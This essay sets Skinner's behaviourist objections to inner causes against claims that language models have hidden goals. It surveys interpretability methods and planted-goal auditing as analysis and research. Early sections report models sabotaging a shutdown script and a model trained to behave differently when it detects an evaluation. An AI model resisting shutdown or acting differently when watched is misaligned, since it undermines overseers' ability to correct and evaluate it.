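# Skinner's objection to inner causes and the claim that AI systems have hidden goals

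## What it means to say an AI system has a hidden goal

In AI research, a hidden goal is an outcome that a trained model supposedly pursues without stating it or being instructed to pursue it. In 2025 the safety group Palisade Research reported that several language models, partway through a task, had sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down. Landymore reported this as a possible sign of self-preservation in *Research Paper Finds That Top AI Systems Are Developing a "Survival Drive"*, while Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributed the behaviour to unclear instructions. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Palisade itself thought it most likely that training had taught some models to prioritise finishing a task over following instructions carefully.

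Everyone in this dispute agrees that the sabotage happened. They disagree about whether to explain it by a drive. A drive is an inner state that pushes behaviour toward one kind of outcome across many situations, as hunger does in an animal. Google DeepMind's team distinguishes harm caused by an ambiguous instruction from harm caused by a model with its own agenda. A developer who confuses the two will apply the wrong remedy, rewording a prompt when the model needs retraining, or the reverse.

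### How a language model gets its behaviour

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, which determines how much one unit's output counts in the next unit's sum. In the simplest case, a layer takes in a list of numbers x and computes h = f(Wx), where W holds the layer's weights and f is a simple fixed function. The numbers in h are called activations, and they are specific to the input the network is processing. In ordinary use, the activations change with every word while the weights stay the same, even between conversations.

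Training sets the weights in two main stages. In pretraining, developers feed the network the beginning of a text, and the network assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. An algorithm compares this prediction with what came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this process uses billions or trillions of training examples and takes weeks or months.

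*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why predicting text is a demanding skill. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs some procedure for multiplication. To continue a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, it needs some way to keep track of David's ambition. So a model contains representations of other people's goals before anyone trains it to be an assistant. Anyone who later finds "ambition" among its activations has to consider that it may represent someone else's ambition rather than the model's own.

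The second stage, post-training, turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers usually train it further on chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions, and then apply reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, a person or an automatic check scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, whether the answer is correct. A psychologist would recognise this as a contingency, a relation between a situation, an act and its consequence under which a learner acquires or maintains a behaviour.

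Programmers don't write a goal into the weights at any point in this process. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short companion piece from the company that makes the Claude models, describes AI assistants as "grown" rather than programmed. Developers do have aims for the model, and they choose texts, examples and scores to suit those aims. Users can also state a goal in plain words, in which case it isn't hidden. But the scores depend only on outputs, and different internal arrangements can produce the same outputs. A model rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests might have come to aim at working code or only at passing tests, or it might have picked up habits that don't deserve to be called an aim. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that many algorithms can solve a given task, so success at the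 task doesn't reveal which one a network uses.

It isn't clear what a hidden goal would belong to. Marks and colleagues hold that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users talk to. On one view they discuss, the network resembles an operating system that runs this character and has no goals of its own, so any hidden goal is the Assistant's. On an opposing view, the Assistant is a mask on an alien agent whose goals may be unlike any human's. An intermediate possibility is that a model trained to maximise users' engagement could learn to switch to whichever character keeps a particular user talking, although no character has engagement as its goal. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains, and they concede that goal-directed behaviour has no well-established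 definition.

### What researchers can measure and alter inside a model

Interpretability is the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. Researchers study a network's activations, which at any one point form a long list of numbers. This list can be pictured as a position in a space with one dimension per number. Early work on image networks suggested that a single unit might stand for a single property, such as *red* or *vertical edge*. Williams and colleagues report that many researchers now suppose properties correspond to directions in this space, each spread over many units and nearly at right angles to the others.

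A probe is a simple classifier that detects a property from a model's activations. The researcher records activations h from, say, honest and deceptive answers, and fits a list of numbers w and a threshold b so that w·h exceeds b for the deceptive ones. When Anthropic audits models before release, it monitors probes for deception and for a model's awareness of being tested. Averaging takes less computation. The researcher subtracts the mean activation over plain answers from the mean over flattering answers to the same questions, and the difference, v, is a candidate direction for flattery. The "persona vectors" that Chen and colleagues published in 2025, for traits such as evil and sycophancy, are directions of this kind.

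Unlike both of these methods, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of features, h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a direction and nearly all the f values are zero on any given input. The researcher then names each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. For example, a feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge becomes the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The list of features depends partly on the researcher's settings, which can change how many there are and how fine or coarse they are. Williams and colleagues don't think this is a fatal problem. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports prediction and intervention, and would give up the hope of a single true list.

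Probes, averages and autoencoders only read a network's activations, and a probe may pick up information that the network carries but never uses. To find out whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers change the activations along it. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction to the activations, h′ = h + αv, or subtract it, and watch the output. Marks and colleagues summarise 2024 work in which Templeton and colleagues injected features for secrecy and sarcasm and got secretive and sarcastic answers. In ablation, researchers remove the activations' component along the direction. For a direction v of length one, this gives h′ = h − (h·v)v. A researcher who ablates the flattery direction would then check whether flattering answers become rarer.

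### Three kinds of claim about hidden goals

People say that a model has a hidden goal on very different kinds of evidence. Sometimes the only evidence is behaviour, as when a model avoids shutdown and an observer infers a drive to survive. Careful experimenters do not make this inference. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a test in which a small model chooses between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios, and warns that a preference for KEEP does not demonstrate a self-preservation objective, motive or intention. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) says more bluntly that tales of AI with a will to survive "say more about us than they do about language models".

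A model's confession of a hidden goal is also behaviour. Marks and colleagues began one Claude model's reasoning with a half-sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips", a stock aim of runaway machines in stories about AI. They consider it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this goal, and more likely that the network supplied the kind of secret an AI character would have.

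In other cases researchers find something inside the model and name it after a motive. In 2025 Wang and colleagues studied emergent misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4o, an effect in which training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, leads to general malice. Marks and colleagues recount that Wang's team used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature they called the "toxic persona", and that steering with it amplified or suppressed the misbehaviour. The team did much more than infer a cause from behaviour, because they could measure the feature and change it. But the name still goes beyond what they measured, since the same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary pretraining text.

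Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the pattern of activity inside the system, from its content, which is whatever the pattern stands for. Williams and colleagues recommend this distinction to interpretability researchers. Steering shows that a particular vehicle affects the output, but it takes further argument to settle whether the content is "toxic persona" or "the sort of thing villains say", and more again to show that either amounts to a goal.

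To test methods for detecting hidden goals, one team trains a model to have a particular hidden goal, and investigators who don't know what it is try to identify it. Their answer can then be checked against the goal the team planted. Developers can certainly plant dispositions. In another 2025 experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, Hua and colleagues trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents stating that it adds type hints, a kind of annotation, to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added them when it had information that an evaluation was under way. This behavior was a habit and hardly a goal. Even if investigators found a real planted goal, their success would validate the method only for planted goals, and goals that arise unplanned may look different inside a network.

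### Skinner and two kinds of behaviourism

B. F. Skinner (1904–90) was an American psychologist and the most widely discussed advocate of behaviourism, which explains the behaviour of people and animals by their interactions with the environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* entry gives the standard example of a hungry rat that presses a lever while a light is on and receives food, which makes it more likely to press the lever when it is next hungry and the light is on. Skinner's method, functional analysis, explains the pressing by finding which outside conditions change it when an experimenter varies them. He objected to inner causes in a 1950 essay, excerpted on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record* page, arguing that theories about intervening steps often discourage the search for those conditions. Skinner's approach is not fashionable now, but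 *Do We Need the Environment to Explain Operant Behavior?* notes that he still topped a list of the world's most eminent psychologists after his death.

Behaviourists have a reputation for holding that science may study only public behaviour, a view called methodological behaviourism. It is a dominant theme in the writings of John Watson (1878–1958), who founded the movement. Its proponents argue that science needs objects everyone can inspect and that mental states are private, so psychology should leave them out.

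Skinner called his position radical behaviourism, and it allows for private events. In 1953 he wrote that his objection to inner states was "not that they do not exist" but that they are not relevant to a functional analysis. In *About Behaviorism, Chapter 1* (B. F. Skinner Foundation), from 1974, he says that radical behaviourism can consider events within the skin and does not dismiss them as subjective. In *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28* (B. F. Skinner Foundation), he says that radical behaviourists may consider private events, if only by inference, while methodological behaviourists have put themselves in a position where they cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nonetheless counts radical behaviourism as partly methodological, because Skinner would not let psychologists treat inner processing as different in kind from overt behaviour. This restricts how psychologists may describe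 inner events but still lets them study those events.

An objection to private, unobservable states would not apply to neural networks, because anyone who holds a model's weights can record every activation. Some interpretability researchers seem to think that behaviourism as a whole therefore does not apply either. Williams and colleagues cite Bereska and Gavves, who in 2024 compared the move from black-box testing to studying a model's internals with psychology's move from behaviourism to cognitive neuroscience. Williams and colleagues find the opposition between studying behaviour and studying internals misleading, since researchers learn what an internal component does largely by altering it and watching the model's behaviour.

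Skinner's objection to inner causes did not depend on their being unobservable. "The organism is not empty", he wrote, and he expected physiology to explain how today's events affect tomorrow's behaviour. A radical behaviourist could accept every probe reading and steering result and still ask what outside conditions produced the inner state and when it affects what the model does. Skinner's objection might rule out claims that AI systems have hidden goals, or it might set conditions that such claims must meet. If it rules them out, announcing a hidden goal explains nothing, however good the measurements. If it sets conditions, a survival drive inferred from a sabotaged script may fail them, while a goal that investigators have traced to the model's training may meet them.

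## What Skinner objected to

Skinner argued against inner causes for decades, for several different reasons. In some passages he called the inner cause another name for the behaviour. In others he allowed that it might be real, but objected that it still needed explaining, that it distracted researchers, or that they could manage without it. He rarely separated these objections, but they need separating because a researcher who answers one by measuring a model's activations may not have answered the others.

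### What counted as a theory in 1950

Skinner's *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?* (1950) began as his presidential address to the Midwestern Psychological Association. His answer was more or less no, although he conceded at the end that doing without theories was probably too much to ask, since "theories are fun". By "theory" he meant an explanation of an observed fact that appeals to "events taking place somewhere else, at some other level of observation". The theorist describes those events in different terms from the fact and measures them, if at all, in different dimensions. Skinner did not count the assumption that nature is orderly as a theory, or a guess about how an experiment would turn out.

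Skinner found three kinds of theory in the psychology of learning. Neural theories explain learning by changes in the nervous system, such as new connections between nerve cells. Mental theories explain it by what the animal finds pleasant or expects to happen. Conceptual theories explain it by events that nobody observes directly, and they aren't meant to describe actual nerves or experiences. Skinner had once suggested that CNS might stand for "Conceptual Nervous System" instead of "Central Nervous System", and he later remarked that people seemed to have taken him seriously.

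Skinner held that in a science of behaviour, every statement about the nervous system is a theory, even if somebody has observed the nerves. He granted that in neurophysiology a statement about nerve connections need not be a theory. But the facts in a science of behaviour are things like a dog salivating at a bell. A statement about the nervous system explains those facts in different terms, and the methods that record salivation can't confirm it.

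By this standard, a direction in a language model's activations is also a theoretical entity when researchers use it to explain the model's output, because it belongs to a different level of observation from that output. This is true even though they can measure the direction exactly. Looking inside the model therefore does not by itself answer Skinner's objection.

When Skinner called an explanation a theory, he was not yet objecting to it. In the same essay he said it would be foolhardy to deny what such theories had achieved in the history of science, and that the inner events might well occur. He asked only whether a science of learning needed the theories and how they affected the people who used them.

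### Expectancy and the unfinished explanation

A psychologist might say that a rat presses a lever because it expects food. Skinner wrote that the job of explaining the pressing then "becomes the task of accounting for expectancy", which he thought was at least as complex and probably harder. In his view, the psychologist has only postponed the explanation, because the inner cause itself needs explaining. This report calls that objection the deferral charge.

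Skinner's best illustration comes from an essay in *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (Skinner, 1969). Bell Telephone Laboratories had sponsored an educational film in which a man pricks his finger and electrical flashes run up his nerves to a television screen in his brain. A little man inside wakes up, sees the screen and pulls a lever, and the finger draws back. The film did not explain why the little man behaved as he did. Skinner observed that explaining this would presumably take another film, and then another. He also did not think that psychologists avoided the problem by breaking the little man into pieces and talking about his wishes, cognitions and motives one at a time.

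Many good explanations also push a problem back a step. For example, a doctor can explain a fever by an infection without saying where the infection came from. Skinner accepted in 1969 that a complete causal sequence might pass through inner "way stations", but he objected when people ended their explanations there. Some people named an anxiety and never asked what had caused it. Others left out the resulting behaviour, as when an instructor says that a trainee can now "identify" enemy aircraft but doesn't say what the trainee does on seeing one.

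Skinner thought that explanations by inner causes obstruct research, because researchers who have named such a cause feel that they have an answer and stop looking for the conditions that control the behaviour. In 1950 he suggested that the main function of learning theory so far had been "to create a false sense of security". He added that theory-led research was wasteful, because most theories are eventually overthrown and most of the associated experiments are discarded with them. In *About Behaviorism*, Skinner (1974) suggested that the habit of citing inner causes is so strong because people notice their feelings just before they act, which makes the feelings look like causes.

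This is an empirical claim that might be true of only some groups of researchers, and Skinner's evidence for it was thin. He guessed in 1969, without giving a count, that psychoanalysts had written thousands of times that a patient repressed a memory because it was painful, and that very few had suggested why it was painful. He supported his claim that research goes faster without theories with experiments from his own laboratory. These show that research without theories can be productive, but they don't compare it with research guided by theories.

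### Two statements, one fact

Skinner made his best-known complaint in the textbook *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), whose text appears in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *The Possibility of a Science of Human Behavior* (2014). People explain a man's eating by his hunger, his heavy smoking by his tobacco habit, and his skill at the piano by his musical ability. According to Skinner, "He eats" and "He is hungry" describe a single set of facts, as do "He plays well" and "He has musical ability", so explaining one statement by the other only repeats it.

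Skinner mocked inner causes with the example of a professor who is said to go to the wrong classroom because his mind is absent. If the professor forgets to set the reading, it has slipped his mind, and if his lectures become disorganised, his ideas are confused. If he repeats other people, he borrows his ideas, and if there is nothing in what he says, he lacks ideas. Whatever the professor does, the speaker can give his mind a property that would produce it. Skinner took this as a sign that the speaker was inventing the cause on the spot.

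Here the inner term only redescribes the behaviour. In other cases the speaker does mean a distinct inner event, but has no evidence for it except the behaviour. Early physiologists inferred processes in the nerves from the acts that those processes were supposed to produce. In his 1953 textbook, Skinner accepted such inferences as legitimate scientific hypotheses, but denied that anyone could use them to explain the behaviour they came from. He gave the example of "shell shock" in the First World War, which doctors attributed, without direct evidence, to damage that explosions had done to the nervous system. The charge of circularity applies to both kinds of case, because the speaker infers the inner cause only from the behaviour it is meant to explain.

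A circular explanation can be repaired with independent evidence, which Skinner said the early physiologists had lacked. "There is nothing wrong with an inner explanation as such", he wrote. He was even more lenient about trait names in the 1969 collection, where he saw no harm in saying that a student gets high marks because of her intelligence, or that a politician takes bribes because of his greed, provided the speaker realises that this only connects one piece of behaviour with others that probably have the same, still unidentified, source. A trait name might even lead a researcher to that source.

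The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a broader reading, in which Skinner's rule was that an explanation of behaviour must not presuppose what it explains. Suppose someone backs away from an object because they perceive it as a walrus. Skinner would not have denied that something happens inside the person, but he would have said that perceiving a walrus also needs explaining. This reading brings circularity very close to deferral, but they are still different problems in practice. A scientist who measures an inner state with an instrument avoids circularity but may still have no idea where the state came from.

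### Names that suggest too much

The name given to an inner cause can mislead even when the evidence for that cause is good. In 1950 Skinner complained that "expectancy" and "excitatory potential" made the probability of a response easy to imagine, but that the "additional properties suggested by these terms" had delayed the search for suitable measures. He preferred to count how often an animal responded per minute, which doesn't suggest that the animal is looking forward to anything.

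In his 1953 textbook, Skinner was willing to use "drive" as a convenient label for the way deprivation and similar operations change a whole group of acts together. For example, a person who goes without water for a long time becomes more likely to drink a glass of water, and also to walk to the kitchen, work a drinking fountain or ask for a drink. In this sense, "drive" does not name an inner state, so it is a much weaker notion than the drive to survive that some people attribute to language models.

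He then described what people wrongly add to the label. Hunger pangs occur only when hunger is extreme, so the hunger drive isn't the sensation many think it is. People normally sit down to eat before they feel any pangs, and keep eating long after the first mouthfuls have stopped the pangs. The drive isn't a bodily condition either. Experimenters keep an animal's hunger steady by holding its weight at a fixed percentage of its well-fed weight, yet nobody claims that the weight is the hunger. And a strong tendency to do something doesn't show that there is a matching deprivation. A compulsive gambler seems to have a powerful drive to gamble, but the word "drive" suggests a hunger that may not exist. Skinner explained the gambling by the fact that wins come after an unpredictable number of bets, which keeps people and pigeons responding at a high rate even when they lack very little.

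The surplus meaning charge is that the name of an inner cause suggests properties that no evidence supports. Skinner collected examples from students who had watched him train a hungry pigeon to turn clockwise by giving it food for closer and closer approximations to a full turn. He asked them to write down what they had seen. Skinner reported in 1969 that they wrote that the pigeon expected reinforcement, hoped that something would bring the food back, observed that its behaviour produced a result, or felt that its action would earn it food. He rewrote each sentence without the mental verb. For example, instead of saying that the pigeon "hoped", he said that it walked around until the food container appeared again. The students had left out the most visible result of the training, that the bird turned more skilfully and more often.

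Skinner thought the students were describing what they would have felt in the pigeon's place. The pigeon may still have expected something, but the demonstration didn't distinguish a pigeon that hoped from one that didn't, and the students wrote as if it had.

### Deprivation, thirst and drinking

Suppose now that the inner state is real, that nobody infers it from the behaviour, and that its name is innocent. Skinner still doubted that a science of behaviour needed it. He set out the argument in the 1953 textbook with a causal chain:

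water deprivation → thirst → drinking

Saying that an animal drinks because it is thirsty is circular if the psychologist infers the thirst from the drinking. If the psychologist infers it from the animal having had no water since yesterday, the deprivation alone is enough to predict the drinking, and thirst adds nothing. Nor does it help to recommend controlling the animal's behavior by making it thirsty without saying how, since in 1953 the only way to do that was to act on the animal from outside, for example by withholding water, feeding it salt or heating the room.

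Skinner made his general argument in words, but it can be written as simple algebra. Let D be the deprivation, T the thirst and B the probability of drinking. If deprivation fixes thirst, T = f(D). If thirst fixes drinking, B = g(T). Substituting the first equation into the second gives B = g(f(D)), which depends only on D and can be written as h(D). An experimenter can find h by varying the deprivation and recording the drinking, without mentioning T. Skinner said that information about thirst might "throw light upon this relationship" but could not change it. In *About Behaviorism*, he gave an everyday example when describing how methodological behaviourists bypass inner states. If a child who has not eaten feels hungry, and a child who feels hungry eats, then a child who has not eaten will eat.

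The algebra is sound, but it doesn't show that thirst fails to cause drinking, since h exists only because the deprivation works through the thirst. It also assumes, as Skinner openly stated, that the chain has no "weak spot." If something other than the recorded deprivation also changes thirst, D alone will not predict B. Skinner himself listed several such things, including sweating, salt in the food and loss of blood, so the function has to include all of them and the ways they combine. He admitted that a term like "hunger" conveniently groups many relations, but he called this simplicity only apparent, because the experimenter still has to deal with each separate operation. The philosopher Carl Hempel and the psychologist Neal Miller later challenged him on this point, among others.

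Skinner argued that a law of behaviour can leave out an inner state if outside conditions fix that state and the state in turn fixes behaviour. But someone who could measure thirst directly could predict drinking without knowing whether the animal had been deprived of water. Skinner recognised this and said that thirst would then be the preferred variable, because it is a present condition and the deprivation may lie in the past. His argument is therefore partly a judgement about what psychologists could observe and control. In 1953 they could arrange an animal's history but could hardly ever observe or alter the relevant state of its nerves.

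### An inner state that failed a test

In the 1950 essay, Skinner considered one inner state and rejected it on the evidence, despite his reputation for dismissing such states without considering them.

When an experimenter stops rewarding a response, the animal makes it less and less often, a process called extinction. According to one common theory, responding builds up an inner state, "reaction inhibition", that suppresses further responding. A difficult response takes more energy, so it should build up more of this state and die out faster than an easy one. Mowrer and Jones published experiments on effort and extinction in 1943, and their results seemed relevant to the theory.

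Skinner pointed out that "faster" could mean two things. His apparatus drew the running total of responses against time, so that a steep line meant a high rate of responding and a bend meant that the rate was changing. Effort might simply lower the rate by a constant factor. The curve for the hard response would then be a flattened copy of the curve for the easy one:

R_hard(t) = c × R_easy(t), where c is less than one.

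If effort works by building up inhibition, however, the curve for the hard response should bend sooner. The two curves should then differ in shape as well as slope, so no single factor c will turn one into the other.

Skinner already had a case in which hunger changed the slope of the extinction curve but not its shape. He had trained eight rats to press a lever, then extinguished the response in four of them on days when they were very hungry and in the other four on days when they were less hungry. When he multiplied the lower curve by a suitable constant, it lay reasonably close to the higher one.

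To study difficulty, Skinner hung a pigeon in a jacket that held its wings and legs but left its head and neck free to peck a key and eat from a food tray. He made pecking harder by moving the bird away from the key. He divided the distances into seven equal steps. At step 3 the bird could peck without noticeably stretching its neck, and at step 7 it could barely reach. Food came at regular intervals, which kept the baseline pecking rate steady. He changed the distance abruptly in the middle of fifteen-minute sessions.

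The bird generally pecked slowly at step 7, fast at step 3, and at intermediate rates at the distances in between. If pecking built up a store of inhibition, and hard pecking built up more than easy pecking, the bird should have stayed slow for a while after returning to an easy distance and fast for a while after moving to a hard one. "Nothing like this occurs", Skinner reported. The rate changed at once in both directions.

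He could also explain why difficult responses had seemed to extinguish faster. Experimenters often count how many responses an animal makes before its rate falls below some fixed level. Suppose an easy response starts at 40 a minute and a hard one at 20, and both rates halve every ten minutes. If the cut-off is 5 a minute, the easy response takes thirty minutes to reach it and the hard one takes twenty, so the hard response appears to extinguish faster even though both declined in the same way.

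The pigeon was still receiving food, so the records show only how effort affects steady responding, and Skinner had to infer its effect in extinction. He wrote only that there "may be no effect upon curvature". A defender of the theory could reply that inhibition fades within seconds of an easier peck. That would reconcile the theory with these records, but inhibition that fades so quickly could hardly build up over an hour and stop the bird from responding. Skinner also found that pigeons used to waiting up to twenty-one minutes for food went on to make more than 6,000 unrewarded pecks with little change of rate, which makes it hard to see why a few hundred should exhaust other birds.

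Reaction inhibition was rejected, which was possible because its supporters had specified what would increase the state and what the state would later do, in conditions other than the ones that had led them to propose it. The circularity charge doesn't apply to a state specified in this way, whatever its other faults. The case also counts a little against the obstruction charge, since the theory had given experimenters a reason to study effort.

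Skinner then looked outside the animal for the cause of the slowing during extinction. Nine pigeons learned to peck at a yellow triangle. When he replaced it with a red one and stopped the food, pecking dropped sharply and recovered only slightly over the next fifteen minutes. When the yellow triangle came back, the birds immediately resumed pecking rapidly, and the usual extinction curve followed. So a bird will slow down merely because the scene has changed. Extinction also changes the scene, since the bird no longer eats between pecks. Skinner proposed that this growing unfamiliarity might account for much of the decline, but he left open whether it accounted for all of it.

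### What he conceded to physiology

Even in 1950 Skinner allowed for "theory in another sense", a formal summary of the data in as few terms as possible, which researchers would construct after finding the relevant variables. By 1969 he was complaining that people had attributed a "Grand Anti-Theory" to him, and he replied by listing many of his own theoretical works.

Skinner made his largest concessions about the nervous system in 1969, when he wrote "Let the black box be opened". He expected that, in a more advanced science, researchers who could observe an organism's momentary state would predict behaviour from that state instead of from the history that had produced it. If they could also change the state directly, they would use it to control behaviour. He thought that drugs had already given a foretaste of this. In 1974 he wrote that an organism behaves as it does "because of its current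 structure". He expected physiologists to someday supply the details, including how past exposure to the environment had produced that structure.

Skinner acknowledged that behavioural laws leave a gap. When an experimenter trains an animal on Monday and sees the effect on Tuesday, the law relates the training to the effect but does not describe what lasted in the animal overnight. In a quotation in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *About Behaviorism, Chapter 13*, he called the future physiologist's account "an important advance" because it would fill such gaps. In another quotation from the same chapter, he insisted that physiology could not invalidate the behavioural laws and would only make the picture more nearly complete.

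Skinner held that researchers must establish what an organism does, and under what conditions, before they can say that an inner process explains it. He thought many physiologists had skipped this step and were looking for the wrong things. They searched the brain for stored copies of past experiences because everyday language describes memory as a storehouse. In his view, training changes the organism, but the change need not resemble a record of the training.

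Skinner made the same point about machines. At a World's Fair, a computer moved lifelike figures using a program derived from sensors on actors' bodies. He warned that if a figure acted afraid convincingly, a careless observer might conclude that there was fear somewhere in the program. But he did not object in principle to machines with purposes. Engineers had already built devices that repeated a response more often when a certain consequence followed it. He said that such a device's behaviour was related to its consequences in the way people traditionally call purpose, and that its designer might not have foreseen what it would learn. A language model after reinforcement learning fits this description fairly well. But for Skinner, the purpose would lie in the relation between the model's outputs and the consequences that shaped them, and no one would need to find a component called "purpose".

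### What the concessions leave standing

Skinner said the early physiologists lacked independent evidence of inner states, which implies that his charge of circularity doesn't apply once someone has such evidence. The charge applies fully to a drive that an observer infers only from a model's sabotage of a shutdown script, but much less to a state that researchers can detect before the model acts.

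Skinner's argument that psychologists can dispense with inner causes is weaker than he acknowledged. He preferred to study outside conditions largely because psychologists could observe and arrange them, which they could not do with nerves. With a language model the reverse is often true, since outsiders may never see the training data, but anyone who has the weights can record and steer the activations. Skinner did anticipate this kind of technique. He wrote in 1953 that even if some discovery let researchers change the inner state directly, they would still have to analyse all the cases in which people control behaviour from outside. He was right, and developers still control models mainly through training and prompts. But this is only a reason to study the outside conditions as well. The inner state is still useful, and it is the better predictor for a researcher who knows it but doesn't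 know the history.

The concessions do not weaken the deferral charge. Skinner left the gap between training and behaviour to physiology, and he expected physiologists to explain how the organism had reached its present condition. Likewise, a researcher who finds a direction that makes a model deceptive still has to explain what in the training produced it. Measurement does not answer the objection about surplus meaning either, because researchers can show that a state exists and affects the output without showing that "fear", "hope" or "toxic persona" is the right name for it. The obstruction charge holds against researchers who announce a survival drive and stop there, but not against those who find an inner state and then look for the training data responsible.

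Some of Skinner's present-day sympathisers object to inner causes for a different reason. In a journal issue for the fiftieth anniversary of *About Behaviorism*, Zilio and Lazzeri argue that behaviourists should oppose inner mental causes less because of problems with the evidence than because of what the mind is. They take the mind to be a set of patterns in how an organism interacts with its environment, not an internal cause of those patterns. If the same holds for a language model, a researcher who found the internal state that reliably produces sabotage, and explained how training put it there, would have found a cause of the sabotage. Whether the model had a goal would still depend on what it does across many situations.

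## Replies to Skinner from psychologists and philosophers

Most of Skinner's critics answered only one or two of his charges, so a reply can succeed and still leave much of his argument unanswered. The first important reply came from two psychologists who shared his dislike of vague talk about inner causes.

### Summaries and hidden entities

In 1948 Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl argued that psychologists were using terms like "drive" in two ways, as intervening variables and as hypothetical constructs. An intervening variable only summarises relations between observed conditions and observed behaviour. Electrical resistance is an intervening variable if it is defined as voltage divided by current, because anyone who accepts the two readings must also accept the resistance. A hypothetical construct refers to something supposed to exist beyond such relations. "Electron" is a hypothetical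 construct, since all the meter readings could be correct even if there were no electrons.

MacCorquodale and Meehl accepted both kinds of term, but objected when a psychologist introduced a term as a harmless summary and later treated it as a thing. Libido, for instance, might begin as a label for a class of sexual behaviour and later be described as something that can be dammed or diverted like water. *Deconstructing, reconstructing, preserving Paul E Meehl's legacy of construct validity*, a later article in *Psychological Assessment*, places the 1948 paper in a long dispute over whether the causes psychologists posit exist physically or are "useful fictions".

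It is hard to define a psychological term purely as a summary of conditions and behaviour. Edward Tolman and two colleagues tried to define a rat's expectancy this way in 1946, and *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (Hempel, 1958) uses their definition as an example. Under the definition, a rat expects food at a certain place if this statement is true of it: if the rat is hungry, has learned a path and finds that path blocked, then it runs down the open path that points straight at the place. But logicians count an "if … then" statement as true whenever its condition is false. On that reading, a rat that has never been near the maze expects food at every place.

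The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had proposed repairing the definition by applying it only to rats that meet the test conditions and leaving the question open for all others. This is safe, but people who attribute an expectancy to a rat in its cage usually mean that the rat is now in a state that would send it down the path if it were tested. That claim goes beyond any observed relation, so it makes the expectancy a hypothetical construct.

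Drive had a similar history. According to *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule*, learning theorists fairly well agreed that drive was an intervening variable linking operations such as withholding food to measured behaviour. Clark Hull's 1943 theory left open the details of how deprivation determines drive, presumably for experimenters to fill in, and until they do, the term summarises relations that nobody has measured.

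The distinction helps answer the charge of surplus meaning. A term that only summarises how deprivation changes eating implies nothing unsupported, but it doesn't name a cause of eating either. Skinner used "drive" in this way in 1953. A hypothetical construct can be a cause, but whoever proposes one needs evidence for everything it adds to the summary. People who say that a model has a hidden goal nearly always mean a hypothetical construct, because they think the goal existed before the model acted on it. They therefore can't answer a request for evidence by saying that "goal" only summarises the model's behaviour.

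### The theoretician's dilemma

Skinner had argued that if deprivation determines thirst and thirst determines drinking, a law can link deprivation directly to drinking. Hempel saw that this argument, if it worked, would work against every science, and he quoted both Skinner and Hull in setting it out. The argument is that if a theory's terms connect one set of observations with another, there must be laws that connect those observations directly, so the terms are unnecessary. If the terms don't connect observations, they are unnecessary anyway.

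In some cases this is correct. The rule that wood floats on water and iron sinks has exceptions, because some woods sink and a hollow iron ball can float. Under a better rule, a solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. An object's specific gravity, s, is its weight divided by its volume, w/v. This rule covers the exceptions and extends to other solids and liquids. But replacing s with w/v in the rule loses nothing, so the theoretical term is only shorthand here.

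Not every theoretical term has a definition of this sort, but a theorem that the logician William Craig published in 1953 seems to make the others dispensable too. Given almost any precisely stated theory, Craig's method constructs a second theory that contains only observational words and has exactly the same observational consequences. So Skinner was right as far as deduction goes. But the new theory's assumptions are the old theory's observational consequences, in one form or another. There are infinitely many of these assumptions, and Craig admitted that they "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight". A scientist also needs the old theory to generate them.

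Hempel then gave an example in which the replacement loses more than convenience. White phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether, and burns the skin. Other substances have some of these five properties, and the theory in the example gives no set of observations that would guarantee that a lump is white phosphorus. Under the theory, white phosphorus also has an ignition temperature of 30°C, and anything with this ignition temperature bursts into flame in air hotter than that.

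A chemist who finds all five properties in a lump will conclude that it is probably phosphorus and therefore expect it to catch fire in warm air. The chemist can't deduce the fire from the five properties, since the first step is only probable. The theory therefore has no observational consequences apart from truths of logic, and Craig's replacement for it is empty. Unlike the theory, the replacement gives the chemist no way to predict the fire.

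Philosophers have argued ever since about how much this proves. One difficulty is that evidence for a hypothesis isn't always evidence for what follows from it. Learning that a playing card is black doubles the chance that it is the ace of spades, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26. If the card is the ace of spades, it must be "either red or an ace". But learning that it is black cuts the chance that it is "either red or an ace" from 28 in 52 to 2 in 26. The phosphorus example avoids this difficulty if the five properties make it very likely that a substance is phosphorus, and not just more likely than before. If the substance is 95 per cent likely to be phosphorus, and phosphorus always ignites, then ignition is at least 95 per cent likely.

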